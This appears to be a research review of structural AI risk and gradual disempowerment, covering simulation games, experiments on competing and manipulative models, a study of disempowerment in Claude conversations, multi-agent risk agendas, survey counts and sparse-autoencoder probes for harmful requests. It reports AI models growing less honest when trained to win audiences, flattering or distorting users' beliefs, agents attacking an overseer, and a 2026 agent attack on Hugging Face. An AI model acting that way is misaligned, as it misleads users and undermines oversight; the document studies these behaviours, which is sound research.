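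The index would then help set up simulations. A researcher would give each simulated person, company or state some rules of behaviour and run the model hundreds or thousands of times. This could test Critch's idea quite directly, since the researcher could replace one reckless company with a cautious one and see whether the outcome changed. The answer would apply only to a world with those rules. Finally, the simulations would provide scenarios for wargames, in which officials and company leaders could try out policies.

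### Who has tried the methods

Kilian's paper proposes these methods but does not apply them, and nobody appears to have published a study that follows the whole sequence from index to wargame. People have used some of the methods separately. For instance, *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates AI adoption.

The foresight exercise with the longest record is Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players representing companies often emphasised safety to governments but gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached very powerful AI at the same time. Agreements to slow down were hard to trust, and deception was common.

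Similar patterns kept appearing with different players, as one would expect from a robust agent-agnostic process. But the designers built the game to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the racing is unsurprising. The evidence is also limited to what the three lead facilitators remembered when an independent expert questioned them. A better test would change the rules for half the groups, for example by letting players verify each other's promises. Someone who did not know which rules each group had used would then score the results.

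### A kind of risk or a way of looking

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) listed structural risks alongside accidents and misuse, as a third kind of risk for organisations to manage. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, thought this was a misunderstanding. They see structure mainly as a perspective one can take on any risk. The Uber crash, for example, was partly an accident and partly a result of bad incentives. It therefore makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They suggest asking how much changing the incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other ways of reducing it, which is a much more useful question for a funder.

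Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, recommended their post but also claimed that the "large majority" of existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival) is structural. If structure is only a perspective, this claim must mean something like "incentives matter in most of the ways AI could destroy us."

Krueger mainly objected that people treat accidents and misuse as the only two possibilities. The word "accident" seems to excuse developers who should have known better, and "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the disaster. Krueger expects most of the danger to come from people in between, who are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

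Part of the dispute was about the word "accident". The research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine-learning systems, a definition that does not rule out negligence. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, pointed out that people are often blamed for accidents. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was more likely than "accident" to excuse people, because it suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger called this a good point.

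Byrnes did agree that the two-way division fails for the most extreme risks. If two countries each use AI to try to win a war, and the fighting kills everyone, each AI may have done what its generals wanted without either side clearly misusing it. Byrnes still wanted to separate cases where an AI does what its designers intended from cases where it does not. The distinction seems sensible, because the first kind of case needs better agreements between people and the second needs better control of the AI.

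A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested borrowing a scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. The scale describes Uber's engineers better than "accident" or "misuse" does, since they probably knew they were adding to the danger. But it covers only what individuals knew and wanted, not why the company put them under pressure.

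The category may also be too broad to guide research. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups risks by the methods that could reduce them. It calls structural risks "a much bigger category" in which each risk often needs its own approach, and focuses its strategy on misuse and misalignment. This focus doesn't show that structural risks are less important.

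In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Stuart Russell classify large-scale harms by who is accountable for them. Their first type covers AI for which no single group is primarily responsible. They note that a classification is useful only if it helps identify new risks or helpful interventions. Sorting harms by whether the day of the month was a prime number, for example, would cover every case but be useless. Clarke seems to have lost confidence in the categories too, and later called them mostly an unnecessary and confusing abstraction. Clarke wrote that the important thing was to remember that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence, incentives or a mixture of the three.

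### From the category to questions and measures

Structural risk as a whole is a topic rather than a stated problem, so it fails the first of the five tests. But stated problems are easy to derive from it. One is whether AI companies shorten their safety testing after a rival announces a release. Another is whether organisations that avoided disasters were under less pressure than NASA and Boeing. A historian or an economist could recognise an answer to either question without reading anything about alignment. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also narrows the topic by examining a single structural risk, the use of AI for reasoning under uncertainty, though it warns that such risks depend on one another.

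The category fails the second test too, because two people could easily disagree about whether the Uber crash belongs in it. Clarke and Whittlestone's question about incentives is better because it allows for degrees. In the ten-company example, changing one company lowers the risk by less than two percentage points, while changing the conditions lowers it by about thirteen. Anyone can repeat that calculation, but we don't know the probabilities for real companies.

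Measurement is easier in a narrow field. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) notes that the related term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of a whole market, and that such risks always depend on the field. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines two quantities for each AI agent. Its reach is the harm it can do using its full abilities, and its containment capacity is the harm that the controls around it can prevent or reverse. A company can work out both from how it has set up the agent, before anything goes wrong.

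For example, if a trading agent could lose £10 million and its controls could recover £8 million, £2 million remains exposed. A hundred such agents expose £200 million. Suppose each agent fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all hundred will practically never fail on the same day. If they come from a single AI model that all the agents share, all hundred will fail together on 1% of days. Inspecting the agents one at a time would not reveal which is the case. However, whoever deploys the agents also chooses which kinds of harm to count, so a bank could apply the measure correctly and leave out everyone else's losses.

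## Structural risk: what has been measured

Critch's stories about automated companies describe people losing control of the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended that worry to culture and government and proposed ways to watch for such a loss of control. Experiments since 2024 have quantified parts of the argument, but most of them measure how AI models write and choose, which is only indirect evidence about how a society works.

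### How people could lose influence gradually

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems serve people because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people to function. AI could weaken both this control and this dependence, even if no AI seeks power.

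People earn wages and spend them, so companies have a reason to make what people want. If competition pushes companies to replace their staff with AI, as in Critch's stories, people may still get richer for a while. Suppose, with invented numbers, that households account for 70 of every 100 pounds spent. If total spending grows tenfold and household spending only doubles, people can buy twice as much as before, but their share of spending falls to 14% and companies mostly produce for other customers. If AI-run companies later bid up the price of land and energy, people might be unable to afford necessities.

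Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. An idea that ruins the lives of those who hold it is therefore at a disadvantage, because they are less able to spread it. If AI writes, recommends and discusses most of what people read, ideas can spread whether or not they are good for anyone. Governments also depend on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and police can block an order by refusing to carry it out. AI would reduce this dependence, much as oil revenue does in Kulveit's earlier comparison.

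People usually correct one of these systems by using another, as when voters demand a law against a polluting company. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this will stop working if people lose influence over all of them at once, because economic power also pays for lobbying and media, and culture shapes what voters ask for. The paper makes this argument in words, but a small invented model shows what it depends on. Let $x$ be the share of today's human influence that remains in each system, and suppose it changes each year according to

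$$x_{t+1}=x_t\,(1-0.06+0.10\,x_t),$$

up to a maximum of 1. AI adoption removes 6% of the remaining influence each year, and people win some of it back by using the other systems, where they are also losing ground. At $x=0.7$, influence grows by 1% a year and people recover. At $x=0.5$, it shrinks by 1% a year and keeps shrinking, although the pressures are the same. The tipping point is 0.6. But if people could always win back 10%, however little influence they had left, they would recover from any starting point. The claim that the loss could become irreversible therefore depends on whether people's power to correct it shrinks along with everything else.

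### Objections

People found new work after earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because it could learn the new jobs too. This is a good argument if AI becomes better than people at nearly everything, as their scenario assumes.

Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. In many democracies they do little paid work and no military service, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. So a group can keep its influence after the economy has stopped needing its labour. A defender of the theory could answer that workers support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves, and that the officials who pay pensions are people too. Neither fact would protect humanity as a whole once AI did all the work. The disagreement is about how long legal rights can last when the economy doesn't need the people who hold them. Pensioners can't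 settle it because they have always lived among workers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume, sometimes implicitly, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This criticism is fair, because if AI badly damaged the economy or the state along the way, it might also damage the chip factories and power grids that further progress needs, and the process could stall. People could still end up worse off, but they would have time to respond.

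*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with a duty to protect people's welfare could also produce this outcome without any rivals. It might find that removing people's power to overrule it barely reduces their welfare, and so remove that power for the sake of efficiency. If this is right, seeing people keep their formal authority but lose real control would not show that competition was the cause. The remedy would also differ, because changing the conditions that all companies face would not address an AI that has no competitors.

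### What to track

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each system. The economic indicators include AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content comes from AI, and for the state, how far AI has entered lawmaking and administration.

Most of these measure how much AI is present, which is easier to count than how much influence people have lost. Suppose the labour share of national income falls from 60% to 30% in two countries. In one, a public fund owns the AI companies, pays every citizen a dividend and has an elected board. In the other, ten families own them. The labour share is the same in both, but most people would say only the second country's citizens have lost much influence.

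*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why better data would not remove this difficulty. It uses a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where they have strong influence. Placing a society on the scale requires value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, and the number does not show how influence is divided among people. A government could still track several indicators separately, without agreeing on a single score, and act if they all worsened together.

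### Models trained to win an audience

In theory, competition pushes AI towards behaviour that nobody would choose for society as a whole. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) looked for this effect in sales, elections and social media. The title refers to an essay by Scott Alexander in which Moloch stands for such competition.

El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write two sales pitches for each of 1,024 products, working from a description. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different biographies, who commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou trained one version of each model on the winning pitches, and trained a second version to predict the customers' comments as well. They did the same with biographies of political candidates and with news articles, and always told the models to stay truthful. They then tested the trained models against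 the originals on new material, and used GPT-4o to check each message against its source.

The table gives the results for the version that also learned from comments. An "extra win" is a percentage point above the 50% that equally good models would get. A "false message" is one that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresentation in sales or as disinformation elsewhere.

| Setting | Model | Extra wins | False messages before | False messages after |
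|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the election messages also rose, by 12% for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose by 16% for Qwen and 40% for Llama. These are relative increases, some from low baselines. For example, the 14% rise in misrepresentation by Llama means that about three more pitches in 1,024 contained misrepresentation.

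The paper's abstract pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside the 14% rise in deception, but deception rose by only 5.7% in the run that produced that sales gain. For elections, it quotes a gain from Llama and harms from Qwen. The table pairs gains and harms from the same run, and dishonesty still rises in five of its six rows.

Two results don't fit well with the idea that models become more successful by becoming less honest. Llama won more readers on social media while becoming more accurate. When Qwen was trained only on winning sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by 57%, but its sales performance improved by less than a tenth of a point. The training itself may have made Qwen less careful, which El and Zou could check by training another copy on pitches picked at random.

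They repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism again increased. But election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Across all the measures and training runs with this audience, harmful behaviour fell in seven of twenty cases.

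In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulated result. This supports the claim that the training makes pitches more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because participants could not buy a product, discover that the pitch was false and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know things that help them penalise fabrications. They also argue that the simulation would be realistic for a market in which AI assistants do the buying, which is a fair point because the customers would then be models too.

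One could reasonably have predicted the overall result from structural theory, which Critch and Alexander had both published years earlier. But the experiment does not separate that theory from a simpler one about single models. During training, the same model wrote both competing pitches, the method kept the one the audience liked, and no second seller ever responded to the first. Developers train chatbots on people's preferences in much the same way, and those chatbots are well known to learn to flatter.

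A more structural experiment would let two sellers adapt to each other over many rounds, then force one to be honest. If the total number of false claims hardly fell because the other seller took the honest seller's customers, that would support the idea that one has to change the conditions sellers face rather than an individual seller. Later versions could add reviews, returns and fines to make the experiment more like a market.

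### Models that prefer model-written text

If AI makes more purchasing and hiring decisions, people could lose out because of how they write. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked five models to choose between two versions of the same item, one described by a person and the other by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and the models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of Llama. Each model saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often people and models picked the item with the model-written description.

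| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The human figures are a check on whether the model-written text was simply better. For products, people preferred the human-written descriptions while the models strongly preferred the model-written ones, so a difference in quality that people can see does not explain the models' choices. However, only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of item. The film comparison is also less controlled than the product one, because the models wrote product descriptions from a list of features taken from the human version but wrote film summaries from just the title and year. The human and model summaries of a film could therefore contain different facts.

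Some models often chose whichever text came first. Showing each pair in both orders stops this order bias from favouring either source, but the overall score still understates any preference between them. For example, if a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of source, and picks the AI-written text in 90% of the remaining cases, it picks the AI-written text only 58% of the time overall (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%).

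Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the public data, covering 21,828 valid choices, and found no clear evidence that models favoured their own writing in particular. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points, which was within the margin of error, and the design would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points. The order of the texts had a much larger effect. In the runs that recorded it, models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time. Żatuchin agrees that the main result stands, so the models seem to share a taste for model-written text in general.

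This makes one structural risk less likely, at least for these models. If each model chose its own prose more often, a company could give its customers an advantage by selling them both the AI that writes and the AI that chooses. Because the models tend to choose the same kind of prose, anyone can get the benefit from any good model. Laurito and colleagues' more cautious scenario remains possible, in which people who can't or won't pay for AI writing are treated worse. They call the cost of avoiding this a "gate tax".

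The size of the effect on a whole economy is uncertain. A buyer whose AI picks worse products because it favors their descriptions loses money, and so has a reason to fix the problem. Laurito and colleagues note that in Gary Becker's classic economic model of discrimination, perfect competition removes the effect of biased employers over time, but that in later models with imperfect markets the effect can last. An experiment with real purchases could show how often the bias leads to a worse choice. It should use current AI models, since those in the study are now several generations old.

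The study was not designed to test *Gradual Disempowerment*, though Kulveit worked on both. Its first version, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), appeared six months before that paper. The hypothesis came from research on discrimination, and the design follows an experiment in Sweden in which identical job applications carried Swedish-sounding or Arabic-sounding names. The 2024 version already included the concern about people losing their place in an AI economy, so nobody added it after seeing the later results.

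### What happens to opinions when AI edits them

A cultural version of the same concern is that AI could shift public debate just by helping people write. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measures how the stance of a post changes when a model improves it. In one case, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model rewrote 400 human-written posts about feminism. The model introduced a statistically significant bias on every topic the researchers tried, and the bias favoured the position on all of them except atheism.

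Atheism is the most informative case. The models expressed a positive opinion of it when asked but tended to make posts less favourable to it when editing, so a regulator who surveyed the models' opinions would have predicted the wrong direction for the editing bias. The bias also depends on the instructions. On abortion, it weakened and then reversed as the text placed before the request became more conservative.

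This is close to what structural theory describes, since each user asks only for a better post and nobody chooses the overall shift. But a shift in posts does not necessarily change what readers believe. Users may also reject edits that change what they meant, and different models may shift posts in different directions.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The first two authors are at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

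The study counts people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mostly measures *potential* for disempowerment. Examples include an AI that confirms a user's belief in a plot against them and an AI that writes every message in a romance while the user just presses send.

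One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the potential for problems in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which applied to 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one type of problem, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

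The researchers also found evidence that some users had been harmed. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret something don't always come back to tell the chatbot.

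The grading is less precise than the percentages suggest. In the validation, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, so a conversation counts as a success even if one calls it moderate and the other severe. The rates for severe cases depend on that distinction. The paper says it does not offer high-precision estimates.

They also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain this, because the rate rose within those topics too. But users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings, so the trend doesn't establish that harm increased.

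The ratings are more relevant to structural risk. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with disempowering potential. They also did so when they had visibly adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted in ways they came to regret. A company that trained its AI to maximise such ratings would therefore have a reason to make it more disempowering, and its rivals would have the same reason.

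Sharma and colleagues tested whether this incentive is present in training. They used a preference model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, to select the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. The rate of disempowering answers did not change much. This suggests that Anthropic's scoring neither strongly rewards the behaviour nor reliably discourages it.

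The study does not measure the loss that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts. It counts a well-informed person who acts on their own values as fully empowered, even if their government no longer needs them. Sharma and colleagues connect the two by suggesting that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI, and that if those teams win while producing work that fits human values less well, the economy and culture will drift from those values. The conversations in the study do not test this. Structural theory helped to motivate the study, but research on flattery by chatbots would have predicted most of the results.

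### An agenda for groups of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, takes a more technical approach. The report, whose 44 authors include Kulveit, argues that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact constantly.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is when agents with the same goal fail to work together, such as two delivery robots that keep blocking each other in a corridor. *Conflict* is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. *Collusion* is when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, such as two pricing programs that keep prices high.

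The report then lists seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- **Information asymmetries:** some agents know things that others don't.
- **Network effects:** a small change in how agents are connected alters what the whole group does.
- **Selection pressures:** training or competition favours bad behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents react to each other in feedback loops.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents can't make credible promises, or they make harmful ones such as threats.
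- **Emergent agency:** a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups create new ways to attack and be attacked.

*Moloch's Bargain* is relevant to selection pressures, and emergent agency is similar to Kulveit's question about when a group becomes an agent. But Hammond and colleagues usually name problems that a computer scientist could start on without first settling such questions. For instance, researchers can study collusion by letting two AI sellers set prices and comparing the result with the competitive price.

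Hammond and colleagues' report combines earlier research and real events with new experiments. The experiments test whether AI drivers can coordinate with partners they haven't trained with, whether falsehoods and bias spread through networks of models, and whether agents attack an overseer without being prompted to. Such experiments can show that a failure is possible and which conditions make it more likely. Drawing conclusions about a whole market would require studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments, which Hammond and colleagues call for.

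In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the agents influenced each other in ways that tests of a single agent would have missed. This makes the agenda look well chosen, but it is only one incident, and a list that covers this many kinds of failure was likely to include something similar.

### Results, outside use and decisions

The experiments clearly pass the third test, because they could have come out otherwise and sometimes did. But they tested claims about how models behave, not the claim that sets *Gradual Disempowerment* apart, which is that institutions stop serving people they no longer need. Researchers could test that claim by predicting, before the data exist, that governments whose revenue depends less on wages will cut spending on their citizens, and then comparing countries as AI spreads at different speeds.

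Outsiders have used work on structural risk more than the other three bodies of work. El and Zou, who work at Stanford, cite neither Critch nor Kulveit in their paper, so they reached a related question independently. Żatuchin checked and refined Laurito and colleagues' result using only public data. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the gradual disempowerment scenario into a flowchart for risk managers, which leads from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to people who cannot afford to live. *Gradual disempowerment*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presents the problem to people choosing what to work on.

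Outsiders have also used the idea in a policy proposal. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should pass a "token tax" on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It supports this partly by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments rely on oil. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for extensive public services. The mistake matters because those two countries are evidence that a state can provide for people whose taxes it does not need. They are weaker evidence about citizens' influence, since neither government answers to voters.

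The fifth test requires a changed decision, so a tax proposal does not pass it. Anthropic came closest by helping to measure disempowerment in its own product and publishing the grading prompts so that other companies can do the same. But the researchers describe their aim as raising awareness, and they do not report that Anthropic trained or released a model differently as a result. OpenAI's safeguards blocked El and Zou from fine-tuning a model on election material, but OpenAI had set that rule before their experiment and had no similar rule for sales or social media.

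## How the output compares with empirical alignment research

Most measurements of structural risk come from training or testing existing AI models, which is how most alignment researchers work, whatever their theory. A funder might therefore ask how much the four bodies of work produce compared with mainstream empirical research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has the fullest figures. It estimates how many people work on each agenda and lists what they published. These figures are useful but easy to misinterpret.

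### How the survey counts

The survey covers the year to 30 November 2025. Arb Research's team collected more than 3,000 links. They took every paper on the preprint server arXiv that mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from the field's main forums. A language model did a first sort. The team then went through the links by hand and assigned about 700 to some 70 agendas, spending about two hours on each agenda.

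This method favours people who publish often and use the field's vocabulary. It would probably miss a theorem about Markov blankets by a physicist who never mentions AI safety. It also misses private drafts and conversations, which matters for a group like Groundless that spreads its ideas largely by talking.

The survey underrepresents structural research most, because it deliberately leaves out policy, strategy and what it calls "indirect risk". Some structural research appears under other headings, such as *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is in an entry about whose values AI should serve. The survey has no entry on boundaries.

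The survey also contained mistakes. A commenter whose work it covered found that three of the titles listed for that work did not exist, although the links led to real papers. Arb Research has since corrected that entry, but the commenter did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

The table shows the entries closest to the four theories and some of the largest empirical ones. FTE stands for full-time equivalent, a count of researchers by working time.

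| Agenda | Estimated FTEs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to agent-level alignment | 5–10 | 13 |
| High-actuation spaces | 1–10 | 7 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 10 | 12 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Capability evaluations | over 100 | 34 |
| Iterative alignment | over 500 | 18 for training methods |

"Alternatives to agent-level alignment" includes Kulveit, Critch and Ngo. "High-actuation spaces" is the older name for Sahil's programme. Capability evaluations test what a model can do. Iterative alignment means adjusting a model by optimising its output, which teams that train commercial chatbots do every day. Adding up the first three rows would count some people more than once, because Arb Research names several people in more than one of them.

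Perhaps a couple of dozen people work on non-agentic alignment theories, compared with many hundreds on empirical methods, so one would expect the theories to have fewer results even if they were equally tractable.

### Why outputs per person mislead

Dividing outputs by people seems to correct for this, and it makes the theorists look productive. Thirteen outputs from 5 to 10 people is 1.3 to 2.6 per person, while 34 capability evaluations from more than 100 people is less than 0.34. The figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 7 for high-actuation spaces, and it is below 0.04 for iterative alignment.

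These figures are not a sound basis for funding research. The staff estimates are rough, and for high-actuation spaces the highest is ten times the lowest. The output counts are uncertain too. The survey's web page *Aligning what?* lists only seven outputs for alternatives to agent-level alignment, which would lower the figure to between 0.7 and 1.4 per person. People who train commercial models put most of their effort into the models. Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work is in its system cards, the long documents that accompany each new model, and a whole system card counts as one output at most.

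The outputs also differ in kind. The next table sorts nine of the thirteen alternatives to agent-level alignment, and the capability evaluations by title. Two evaluation titles appear twice in the survey, so the table counts 30 distinct titles. A few could reasonably go in another row.

| Kind of output | Alternatives to agent-level alignment | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | 0 | 0 |
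| Experiment or data analysis | 0 | 14 |
| Dataset, benchmark or software tool | 0 | 6 |
| Essay, talk, survey, proposal or other | 9 | 10 |

Nine of the thirteen items are essays, talks or proposals, including Ngo's essay on scale-free agency, a recorded conversation with the technology executive Emmett Shear, and two academic papers that propose directions for research. These nine would make up more than two thirds of the total even if the other four were all theorems and experiments. The share for capability evaluations is a third, and one of the items in that third is an announcement of research grants.

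A long list of essays is weak evidence of tractability, because a reader usually can't show that an essay is wrong. An essay can still be more useful than a benchmark that nobody uses. Critch's essay of stories about automated companies, for example, gave later researchers something to test.

The recount also slightly understates the theories' output, because their more checkable results appear under other headings or not at all. For example, El and Zou's experiment on models that compete for an audience appears under two other agendas in Arb Research's classification.

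### How sparse autoencoders work

Applying the five tests to one empirical agenda is more informative than counting. Sparse autoencoders are a good choice because research on them also began with an ambitious idea, that a neural network contains a set of natural parts that a method could find.

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents each concept by a combination of numbers, and the combinations overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate these combinations. It describes each list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each feature will mean something to a person.

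In a common version, $x$ is the activation and $f$ lists how strongly each feature is present:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{1}x+b_{1}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{2}f+b_{2}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^{2}+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

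Suppose, in an invented example, that activations have only two entries. The feature "dog" is (1, 0), "car" is (0, 1) and "French" is (0.71, 0.71). The activation (0.71, 0.71) could mean "French" at strength 1, or "dog" and "car" at strength 0.71 each. Both reconstruct it perfectly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.42 in the second, so the autoencoder represents the activation as "French". This simpler description is wrong if the text was about a dog in a car. In a real model, nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

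### A test that sparse autoencoders lost

Researchers at Google DeepMind had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether that work was producing useful results. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if the method would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, it should already make something new possible. They looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability and on which they expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage.

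Smith and colleagues chose to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. The standard tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the activations and learns the weights from labelled examples. They compared it with probes that could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected a probe built from a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in the training examples, and so to do better on unfamiliar prompts.

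They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts to Google's open model Gemma 2, then tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test included jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A combination of about twenty features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given only the reconstructed activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder discards information about harmful intent.

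The method did have one success, revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team removed these differences, which made the comparison slightly less favorable to sparse autoencoders, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned those patterns and failed on new prompts.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found their own result disheartening, but not enough to justify a change of direction. But other groups had found similar failures in related tasks, and there were few clear successes. The team therefore gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and moved to other projects, such as studying how training changes a model. They kept the method as a tool and still expected it to help researchers investigate puzzling behaviour.

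*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. It found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders (SAEs) even at spotting accidental patterns and poor data. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. In a companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers, who say they "really wanted SAEs to win", recall that promising results repeatedly fooled them until they found a strong enough baseline.

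### Sparse autoencoders on the five tests

The agenda's original hope of finding a model's true concepts is not a well-defined problem, because there is nothing to check an answer against, and Smith and colleagues doubt that such concepts even exist. The work on boundaries began with much the same difficulty. Researchers could test the agenda only once they had replaced the large question with a smaller one, such as whether a few features can detect harmful requests better than a linear probe.

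The second test gives a mixed result. Anyone can compute how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input and how many features it uses, but improving those scores did not make the method more useful, and Smith and colleagues recommend putting much less effort into it. It is also doubtful that the features themselves are well defined. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, a paper listed by Arb Research, reports a problem like the one with the algorithm that found different boundaries in the same burning fuse.

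The agenda easily passes the third test because the experiment could have supported or contradicted the researchers who ran it, and it contradicted them. It also passes the fourth, because researchers at many institutions have used the method or corrected claims about it.

The fifth is harder to decide. DeepMind changed how its researchers spend their time, but that isn't a decision about how to train or release an AI. Smith and colleagues expect linear probes to be useful for monitoring the largest models with little compute. If a developer adopts these probes, the project's most practical result will be a simple method that sparse autoencoders failed to beat.

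Because research on sparse autoencoders was tractable, a team that hoped they would work was able to discover that they did worse than something simpler, and move on. A funder who backs boundaries or live theory today has no comparable way to find out whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

Some other researchers kept working on the method. Arb Research's survey lists 44 outputs on it, more than on any other topic except attempts to break models' safeguards. Some of those papers must have been well under way before DeepMind published its results, and others try to fix the problems. Smith and colleagues had themselves praised one fix, a way of training the dictionary that reduces a known fault in how features divide up concepts.

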